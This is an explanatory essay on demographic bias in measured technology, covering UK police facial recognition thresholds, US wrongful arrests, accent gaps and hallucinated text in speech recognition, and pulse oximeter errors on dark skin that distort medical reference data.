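The Home Office had already seen signs of the problem in its own tests in 2022. In those tests, the new algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey described these results in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that drew on internal police documents. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023.

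Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Both percentages count wrong candidates as well as right ones, so the fall doesn't show how many correct matches the police lost. On the laboratory's images, a threshold of 0.9 still finds 92% of the people who are in the database. If police images behaved the same way, a 14% return rate would mean that at most about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. About three-quarters of the searches that returned a candidate at the old threshold would then have returned only wrong ones, and the police would have lost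 mostly false leads. But police images are worse than the laboratory's, so the higher threshold probably also removed many correct matches. To know the proportion, the police would have had to record how many of the lost leads were right.

The council's lead for the database said that the decision was "not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported. The argument is serious because a missed match can leave a rapist free. But false matches harm people who have been in custody before, and in the laboratory's results the false match rate was highest for Black women.

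The public learned of the results on 4 December 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, forces had by then run about 350,000 since restoring the lower threshold. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

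The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, which suggests the operational threshold was in that range. In the same summary, the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with false positive rates for Black women of 9.9% at 0.8 and 38.5% at 0.75.

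There were two separate failures. Until the tests of 2022 and 2024, the errors went undetected because forces had been running searches for years without good measurements of who was wrongly appearing in the results. After September 2024, the police chiefs knew about the errors and had a setting that reduced them, but the forces preferred more leads to fewer errors, so another test or a larger sample would not have changed the outcome.

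### Whether human review catches the errors

The Home Office responds that people check every result and the software makes no decisions by itself. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer reviews any match that the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office adds that these safeguards were in place before the test, and that forces have since reissued the training and guidance. If the checks work, a false match takes up a few minutes of an officer's time and does not affect the innocent person.

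The laboratory tested only the software, not the effect of human review. There is reason to doubt that reviewers reliably catch the software's errors, because it selects the people who look most like the suspect, and they are harder to tell apart than two random faces. David White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), gave people lists of candidates that a passport system had selected. Students made errors on more than half of the lists with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, although a group of highly trained specialists did about 20 percentage points better. UK police operators have training, but it is unknown whether they perform like the officers or the specialists.

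Real cases are also ambiguous evidence. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. Two months later, police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved this kind of search, according to Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime. One known wrongful arrest among hundreds of thousands of searches could mean that review works well, or that few mistakes are discovered.

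The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into how forces use the tool, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, they found that officers had sometimes relied on a possible match without making enough other checks, that forces did not always record their use of the tool, and that some had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument, which depends on officers making the checks every time. Missing records also make it hard to find out how often the checks failed.

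The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share had been 56% before the brief change to a stricter setting in 2024 and 14% during it, so the police were evidently not using that setting for most of the year to March 2026.

### The replacement and the new law

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to bring a new algorithm into operation in 2026. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), which covers the algorithm intended for a new national matching service, suggests that it comes from the company Idemia. By November 2026 the date had moved, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) states that forces will be able to start using a new algorithm in 2027. By then, police will have kept using the Cognitec algorithm for at least two years after police chiefs learned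 of its bias.

The Home Office has also begun to make a stronger claim about the replacement. In December 2025 its spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", but the 2026 announcement said it was proven to be "without bias". In the Cognitec test, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85 and white women had no false positives, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to assess as statistically significant. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant. A test with fewer people finds fewer significant differences, so by this criterion alone smaller tests would make more systems look equitable. The new algorithm may well be much better, but a result of "no significant difference" is useful only alongside the number of people in each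 group and the largest gap the test could have missed.

Under the government's legal plans in the same announcement, police will have to use technologies that have passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The government will consult a new watchdog on a legal code of practice that sets standards. The watchdog will also scrutinise police use, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a tool. The Home Office's response to a public consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), extends the framework to other public bodies and merges existing oversight roles into the new watchdog.

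A duty to test would address the earlier lack of good measurements, but it would have done less in September 2024, when the police had an independent test and set its implications aside. The announcement gives no deadline for publishing test results or acting on them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), welcomed the plans but asked which powers the law itself would contain, who would judge whether a technology works acceptably, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The details are due in the Police Reform Bill.

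### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The consequences of a false match are better documented in the United States, mostly through lawsuits and journalism. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition had linked a blurry security image to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him. Her choice was not independent evidence, because the software had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video. Police held him for about 30 hours.

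Published counts of such arrests differ. Six people, all of them Black, were known to have been falsely accused in this way when the New York Times reported on Porcha Woodruff in August 2023. Detroit police had arrested Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. Two later cases, those of Trevis Williams and Angela Lipps, bring the total to at least ten. New York police arrested Williams, a Black man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described, in April 2025. Lipps is a white woman from Tennessee.

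The counts differ mostly because of their dates, but also because of their definitions. Harvey Murphy, a Houston man, alleges in a lawsuit that police arrested him after a retailer's face search, so a count limited to police searches leaves him out. All the counts are minimums, partly because some suspects never learn that police used the software. For the same reason, the cases can't show how much more often false matches lead to the arrest of Black people than of other people. Measuring that would require knowing how many searches police ran for each group and how many wrongful arrests went unnoticed.

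Lipps spent nearly six months in jail after face recognition connected her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Bank records eventually showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. She was about 50 and white, and the UK laboratory measured the lowest false positive rates for white people and for people over 41.

Lipps's case is less surprising if a search always returns its closest candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, somebody else comes first, usually someone of the same race and sex. In the laboratory's figures, with equal numbers of searches for all six groups, white people made up 12% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.7 and 30% with no threshold. A search without a threshold exposes everyone in the database to false matches, including people in the groups with the lowest error rates. An algorithm with equal error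 rates across groups would not have protected Lipps from investigators who trusted a lookalike.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, goes further and holds that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). The wrongful arrests support a narrower conclusion, because in the cases the Washington Post examined, police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

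Detroit's police knew that the software made mistakes. In June 2020, James Craig, then their chief, estimated that it would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. Less than three years later, officers arrested Woodruff, again after a face search and a photo line-up. In 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. It also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which officers had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

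## Speech recognition and the benchmarks that left speakers out

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests before each release to catch regressions, which are cases where a change breaks something that used to work. Speech recognition developers use benchmarks the same way. If a new version's word error rate on a benchmark rises from 4% to 7%, the developer will notice and probably hold the release. But the developer would release a version whose error rate had risen from 20% to 35% for speakers who aren't in any benchmark, because they would have measured neither rate.

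This protection matters most when a developer is trying to improve something other than accuracy in English. Meta built its MMS model to cover many more languages, Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM as an open near-copy of OpenAI's Whisper, and Alibaba wanted Qwen-Audio to do more kinds of task. Metzger and colleagues point out that such teams run the standard English benchmarks partly to show that accuracy in English hasn't fallen too far. In the reports on ten families of models, they counted 61 tests on benchmark collections, only 12 of which covered different accents of English at all. Four of the ten reports had no such test. All ten included tests of mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks, phone calls and lectures.

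*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a regression that did not show up on an English benchmark. The developer Mesolitica had retrained a version of Whisper for Malay. On LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of English audiobook readings, the retraining lowered the word error rate from 4.5% to 3.5%. Zolkepli also tested both models on 58 languages, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words because some languages don't put spaces between words. In a typical language, the error rate rose from about 10% to 105%, which means more errors than there were characters in the correct transcript. Zolkepli didn't tell the models which language to expect, which may have made the increase look larger.

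### Whether newer systems closed the gap

In 2026, Metzger and colleagues reported how speech recognition of English accents had changed over four years. They tested 16 systems, released by eight organisations between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight datasets that none of the developers had used. For each dataset, they took the highest average word error rate for any accent and subtracted the rate for a standard accent. The standard was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other.

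The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. On one, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On the other, which has the Irish speakers, the gap narrowed for most of the period, then widened with each of the last three releases, back to its four-year average.

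They also looked at every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one, and averaged the increases in word error rate:

| Dataset | Minority accent | Average increase, minority accent | Average increase, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read aloud | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
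| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, human rights text | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. The largest increase was for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading short English sentences. Their word error rate was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, from May 2023, than with the December 2022 version of Whisper. NVIDIA's Canary, released in 2025, has an error rate of 5% on a public leaderboard, but it did worse than the first Whisper for Nkore speakers on one of the sentence lists. It transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

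MMS is a separate system, not a new version of Whisper, so satisfied Whisper users did not have to switch. The comparison is relevant to a company that replaces an old system with a newer one from another supplier, but it can't show that any developer's own product got worse for its existing users. Most of the accents belong to people who learned English as a second language, so the results provide little evidence about regional or ethnic dialects within the United States.

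The eight datasets come from only four collections, and four of the datasets contain the same ALLSTAR speakers. ALLSTAR has 102 second-language speakers from 21 backgrounds, or about five for each, so the 65-point increase may depend on a few people. Picking the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical minority accent. For unscripted speech, the standard accent comes from a single recording of one of the researchers. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the gap may have narrowed modestly on some of the other six datasets too.

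The study also does not establish that the missing benchmarks caused the increases. Error rates that are already high may vary more from one system to the next. MMS, which had the largest increases, came with no accent tests, but Canary's developers had run three. The results are strong evidence against the idea that gaps between accents close by themselves as systems get newer.

### Race, dialect and the tape recorder

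*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) brought unequal speech recognition to wide notice. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with native speakers, 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in two parts of California. The researchers cut the interviews into clips averaging 17 seconds and matched 2,141 clips from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length.

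The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for Black speakers, with gaps ranging from Microsoft's (27% against 15%) to Apple's (45% against 23%). Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong is unusable, 23% of the clips of Black speakers had unusable transcripts, against 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

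Vocabulary and grammar did not seem to be the cause. For both groups, the systems' vocabularies included 98 to 99% of the words spoken, and the Black speakers' word sequences were slightly easier for publicly available language models to predict. Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Most systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers' versions. This suggests that the errors came from how the words sounded, and the researchers attributed them to pronunciation and rhythm that were too rare in the training data.

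But the recordings also sounded different because the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape and all the others were digital. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, tested Whisper on a larger release of the same collection of Black speakers. Its error rate was 56% in Princeville and 25 to 27% at two sites in Georgia. They then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a documentary film in which Princeville residents were recorded with professional equipment, and the error rate was 29%.

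If tape explains the whole difference, it nearly doubled the errors. Reducing Princeville's median error rate in the 2020 study by the same proportion would lower it from 38% to about 20%, the same as Rochester's, although Princeville's speakers used four times as many features of African American English per word. The objection also applies to the identical phrases, since a phrase on a cassette is harder to recognise whoever says it.

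The film is an imperfect comparison, though, because it has different speakers, who may talk more formally on camera, and a film editor presumably keeps the clearest passages. Li and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they had no white speakers for comparison. They also found that language models trained on the other sites predicted Princeville's wording least well, so both the dialect and the tape may have raised the error rate.

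More importantly, the cassettes can't explain the high error rate in Washington, where the interviews were digital. More than half of the Black speakers in the 2020 study lived there, and their median error rate was 31%, against 15% and 18% for white speakers at the two Californian sites. Rochester's speakers, who used the fewest dialect features, had a median of 20%, close to the white speakers' rates. Excluding Princeville therefore leaves a large gap for Washington and a small one for Rochester, which is the order one would expect if dialect matters.

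The Californians could still have had a regional advantage. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed that difference by using speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, who all read the same word list under the same recording conditions. Four commercial systems from 2022 had average error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Each group had only four speakers, and IBM's system had no gap between Black and white speakers. But people use fewer dialect features when reading single words aloud than when chatting, so the test probably understates the gap in conversation.

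Even allowing for the objection, there is very probably a real gap, at least for people who speak with many dialect features. The 2020 study's figure of 16 points probably overstates the effect of dialect alone, but the five-point figure comes from eight people reading a word list, which is too little evidence to use it instead.

Whisper's developers included the collection of Black speakers among their benchmarks but published only one average for all of it. Li and colleagues found error rates from 14 to 33% depending on the site, so an increase at a single site could easily go unnoticed in the average.

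### Sentences nobody said

Some errors barely affect the word error rate, even when the test includes the right speakers. People with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or another brain injury, often pause for a long time between words. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 interview clips through Whisper in the spring of 2023. The clips came from people with aphasia and a comparison group without it.

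In 187 clips, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody said. One speaker explained that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this perfectly and then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another speaker broke off in the middle of a sentence about Cinderella and the prince, and the transcript continued, "Thank you for watching!" The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful because they described violence, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader or an official website.

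The true number of invented passages may be higher. To find candidates, the researchers ran every clip twice, a few days or weeks apart, and looked for long differences between the transcripts, because invented text tends to change from run to run. They would have missed any invented passage that came out the same both times.

Long pauses trigger these inventions because Whisper's decoder, the part that produces the transcript, generates each piece of text from both the sound and the text so far. When someone is speaking, the sound largely determines the next piece. During a pause, the sound provides almost no information, so the output depends mostly on which words usually come next in the training data. That data came from the internet, which probably explains the thanks to viewers.

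Recordings of people with aphasia contain much more audio without speech. Their clips averaged 15.5 seconds for 12 words, or about 1.3 seconds per word, while the comparison group's averaged 7.8 seconds for 16 words, or about 0.5 seconds per word. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) confirms that the length and position of stretches without speech affect how often Whisper invents text, and reports that changing the model's settings helps only a little. Zolkepli played a later version of Whisper 42 clips of background room noise with no speech at all, and it wrote words for 62% of them.

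The word error rate barely reflects invented text because it counts invented words like any other errors. The 13,140 clips contain roughly 189,000 spoken words. If each of the 187 inventions was ten words long, together they would add one percentage point to the overall error rate, including 0.4 points from the harmful ones. Writing "a" for "the" once in every hundred words would raise the rate by the same amount, even if some of the inventions falsely accused a speaker of murder. The effect on an individual speaker's error rate can be much larger. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper's error rate averaged 38% for people with aphasia and 25% for others, and the highest individual rates came from long inventions and from passages that Whisper had skipped as silence.

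Benchmarks also tend to leave out the kind of audio that causes speech recognition systems to invent text. Their makers usually cut recordings into clips that start and end with speech, and a clip with no words has no word error rate because the formula would divide by zero. Zolkepli searched two collections built largely from YouTube for signs of invented text and found them in 0.4% of clips in the collection that had been cut to speech, compared with 55% in the uncut one.

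A reader is also less likely to notice a fluent false sentence than a garbled one. MMS produced "please costella escr to bring these things" for a Korean speaker, and anyone reading that can see the error and go back to the recording. Whisper added "That's my daughter" to a story about a girl and her cat. The speaker might have said that, and the correct words around it make it more believable. A doctor or court clerk who has only the transcript would need some other reason to doubt it.

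### What changed in 2026

Two methods published in 2026 sharply reduce invented words, at least on recordings without speech. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on sounds without speech, paired with blank transcripts, and on computer-generated voices saying phrases such as "thank you for watching". The share of room-noise clips with invented words fell from 62% to 2.4%, and the model became better at transcribing those phrases when a voice said them. On other real audio without voices, it still wrote words in 48% of cases, down from nearly all.

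The second kind of example was important. The developer of a Malay version of Whisper had added sounds without speech to its training data, but no such phrases. The model produced no text for most noise clips, but it also recovered only 41% of the phrases that were spoken, against 70% for a standard Whisper model, and left out 58% of clips with repeated speech. People who repeat words while searching for the next one would have speech missing from their transcripts instead of invented text added to them.

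In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) reduce invented text without retraining the model. They compare Whisper's internal numbers on noise clips that cause it to invent text with those on noise clips that don't, and subtract the difference while the model runs. When they applied this only where Whisper assigned some probability to nobody speaking, the average rate of invented text fell from 31% to 3.7%, but the model rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech as silence, depending on its size and the test.

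Those rejected clips came from people reading audiobooks. Speakers with long pauses or weak voices could well lose more, because Whisper is presumably more likely to mistake their recordings for silence, but the paper has no results for them. The most direct evidence comes from an older paper, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), whose modified version of Whisper produced no harmful inventions on the aphasia clips from the 2024 study, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by the same five researchers as *Careless Whisper*, calls for audits that involve the communities affected.

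The fixes will also take time to spread. According to Zolkepli, people still download one 2023 version of Whisper about 4.6 million times a month, and several newer systems were trained on Whisper's transcripts. The developers of those newer systems first filtered out the sentences Whisper had invented. This gives the new models cleaner examples but also removes the cases that could have taught them to output no text.

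### Languages without an error rate

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* describes a product's list of supported languages as a policy about whom the product serves, and mentions systems that fall back on English for speakers of unsupported languages.

Leaving unsupported languages out of the word error rate can reverse a comparison between products. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 averages 8.1% on the 25 languages it covers, nearly all of them European, compared with 9.9% for Whisper on the same languages. But Whisper covers 99 languages. A blank transcript has a word error rate of 100%, because every word is missing. If Canary were scored at 100% on each language it doesn't support, its average across all 99, weighted equally, would be about 77%. Weighting by number of speakers would change the figure, but either method would count the people the usual average leaves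 out.

Even when a speech recognition system supports a language, its transcripts may not be usable. Zolkepli found that a recent version of Whisper got at least 15% of characters wrong in 23 of the 58 languages tested.

Language coverage is growing quickly. Meta's Omnilingual model, from November 2025, handles more than 1,600 languages, and for many of their speakers even a poor transcript may be better than none. But in tests by Metzger and colleagues, its word error rate for Irish speakers of English was 5.7 points higher than that of Google's October 2025 system. Meta's report on the model included no test of English accents.

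### What targeted data can do

Training on speech from a neglected group can greatly reduce recognition errors. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, describes a project by Madden and colleagues that gathered about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. Whisper's large model had a word error rate of 89% on Patois, while the smaller medium model had a rate of 30% after training on the new recordings.

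Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results: error rate = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269), where M is the size of the model and D is the amount of data. Doubling the data cuts the error rate by 17%, and doubling the model's size cuts it by 16%. These effects are almost equal, although Galbraith and colleagues take the formula as a reason to prefer more data to larger models. The returns also shrink quickly. Cutting the error rate from 30% to the 5% typical for standard English would take about 780 times as much data, if the pattern held that far.

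Gains are smaller when the starting point is better. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a speech recognizer that was trained further on recordings a model had picked out as likely to contain African American English. The error rate for that dialect fell by 7.7% of its previous value, and the gap with mainstream American English fell by 38.9%. The gap can shrink by a much larger percentage than the error rate if it was small to begin with. For example, if the mainstream error rate stayed at 8%, a fall from 10% to 9.2% for African American English would shrink the gap by 40%.

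Training on new data can also make a model less accurate on other speech. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on interviews from their collection of Black speakers, and its average error rate on other interviews from the collection fell from 34% to 27%. Its error rate on the documentary about Princeville rose from 29% to 82%, although they had expected an improvement there too.

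## Medicine, where the reference measurement can be wrong

The right answer is often harder to get in medicine than in face recognition, where the developer knows whose face is in each photograph, or in speech recognition, where the developer can listen to the recording again. A medical test's reference measurement, the answer it treats as correct, may come from another instrument, a doctor's notes or an insurance record. Any of these can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. If the reference measurement is wrong for a group, even a disaggregated evaluation, which reports each group's results separately, may show no gap between groups.

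Suppose two groups each include 100 people with a disease, and doctors have recorded it more reliably in one group than in the other. A developer trains a model on these records and tests it on similar ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases that doctors recorded | 90 | 70 |
| Recorded cases that the model finds | 81 | 63 |
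| Sensitivity according to the records | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 81% | 63% |

Testing more people from group B would only measure the same misleading 90% more precisely. A better model might even look worse. If it also found 20 of the 30 people in group B whom doctors had missed, the test would count those 20 as false positives. Evaluators need a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's fault to see the gap.

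### How skin pigment changes an oxygen reading

The pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, is probably the best-documented example. The device isn't AI, but developers train and test models on hospital records that include its readings.

Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, describe how the device uses this. For each colour, it divides the part of the light signal that varies with the pulse (AC) by the average signal (DC). It then compares the two colours:

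R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

A stored table converts R into an oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

The division is meant to cancel the effect of everything that doesn't pulse, including bone and skin. But R also depends on how far each colour travels through the finger, and the table assumes that the ratio of these distances is the same in everyone. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light and changes how it scatters, so a table that is accurate for light skin may be inaccurate for dark skin.

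Small differences between the distances that red and infrared light travel can change the reading. With standard absorption values and equal distances, a true saturation of 88% gives an R of about 0.58. If infrared light travels 10% farther than red in one patient, R falls to 0.53, and a device that assumes equal distances displays 90%. With a 20% difference, it displays about 91.5%. Real devices use tables that manufacturers derive from measurements of volunteers, so the exact errors will differ, but the problem is the same if few of the volunteers have dark skin.

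### The Michigan comparison

Doctors at the University of Michigan who were treating critically ill Covid-19 patients, many of them Black, noticed that oximeter readings kept differing from blood tests, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. Michael Sjoding and colleagues then compared the two measurements in their hospital's records from January to July 2020, and in records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals from 2014 and 2015. They used only pairs taken within ten minutes of each other.

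They counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88% when the reading was 92 to 96%, a range that would not usually alarm anyone. Doctors call this mismatch occult hypoxemia, or hidden low oxygen.

| Records | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

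Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them.

The comparison is weakened by its use of patients' reported race instead of their skin colour, and by its inclusion of only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding's team pooled several manufacturers, so a hospital can't tell from the result whether its own model is at fault. In a study of Covid-19 patients cited in the same paper, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8% in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in white patients when true saturation was between 85 and 89%. Skin pigment alone would not obviously produce that order.

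The basic finding has held up, though. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (2022) found that hidden low oxygen was more common among Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. The evidence about harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a research review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently do worse than others, but that there are too few comparable studies to say how much this adds to racial differences in outcomes. Stanford REAP's *How a Biased Medical Device Is Widening the Racial Health Gap* describes work by the economist Marcella Alsan in which the biased readings led to less follow-up care for Black patients.

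### Why it took decades

Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues that Medical Brief summarises in *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2005, a laboratory team led by Philip Bickler showed that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. The anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas brought the subject to general readers in an August 2020 essay in Boston Review, which Sjoding's team cited. Most of the long delay was therefore between the first evidence and any action by hospitals, manufacturers and regulators.

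One reason the oximeter's error went largely unnoticed is that most patients did not also have the arterial blood test that could have exposed it. That test requires a needle in an artery and gives a single reading, while an oximeter is painless and reads continuously. Al-Halawani and colleagues note that oximeters have largely replaced the blood test in many settings. A nurse who saw one mismatch between the two could reasonably blame a cold finger or a loose clip. Covid-19 brought many Black patients with low oxygen into intensive care at once, where staff took both measurements repeatedly.

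Patients could not reliably catch the errors either, because some people with low oxygen have no symptoms and so have no reason to question a reading that looks normal.

A device could also pass the usual accuracy test despite large errors in a small group. Manufacturers report a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose a device's readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 points, but are also b points too high in people with dark skin. The FDA suggested in 2013 that such people make up at least 15% of the test participants. If they supply 15% of the readings, the overall error is √(2² + 0.15b²), which stays below a limit of 3 points as long as b is less than about 5.8. The device could therefore pass while showing 94% for dark-skinned patients whose true saturation averaged just over 88%.

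Many manufacturers may not have followed even the 2013 advice, which was voluntary. Johns Hopkins researchers searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A manufacturer could have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary, so the figures measure disclosure better than testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix for Pulse Oximeters* adds that manufacturers can get a new device cleared by showing it is substantially similar to an older one, which allowed a fault from the 1980s to persist in new products.

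### The unfinished US guidance

In 2021, the FDA warned that skin pigment can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. It held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. The draft recommends testing the devices on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone bands. The volunteers breathe less oxygen than usual while researchers compare the device's readings with oxygen levels measured in blood samples.

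A device should still have an overall error below 3 points. Its average error should also differ by less than 1.5 points between any two bands when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85%. The device in the example above would fail badly. Manufacturers must show with statistical significance that they meet these limits, which is harder with a small or noisy test. This requirement avoids the weakness in the UK face recognition test, where a smaller sample would have made the software look fairer.

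The draft deals less well with combinations of problems. The 2022 expert panel thought poor circulation, along with skin pigment, explained part of the errors. But the healthy volunteers used for testing mostly have good circulation, and the draft's recommended check for poor circulation uses a machine that simulates a weak pulse. A device could pass both tests without being tried on a dark-skinned patient in shock.

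The guidance is still a draft and would not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has put the final version on a second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency publishes documents on that list if it has the resources. According to MedTech Dive, it also wants manufacturers of existing oximeters to check their devices across skin tones, and plans to list online those labelled as performing equally well. Medtronic has already announced FDA clearance for a processor that it says is designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

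### When a faulty reading becomes the right answer

An oximeter's error can affect diagnoses that depend on its readings. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too little at night. Under one common rule, a sleep clinic counts a disturbance only if the oximeter shows a drop in oxygen of at least 4%.

Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a test of this rule by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham. They identified breathing disturbances from airflow, then checked how many also met the oxygen rule. The proportion was 21% lower for Black than for white participants in one large study and 20% lower in another. They found no comparable difference when they scored the disturbances by the heart's response.

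Suppose a white patient has 30 breathing disturbances an hour and half of them meet the clinic's rule for being counted. The clinic counts 15, a common cut-off for moderate sleep apnea. If the share is 20% lower, at 40%, for a Black patient who also has 30, the clinic counts 12 and calls the condition mild. A smartwatch trained to predict the clinic's score could match it perfectly for both patients. Breaking the watch's results down by race would then show no gap in accuracy, because the undercount is in the clinic's score.

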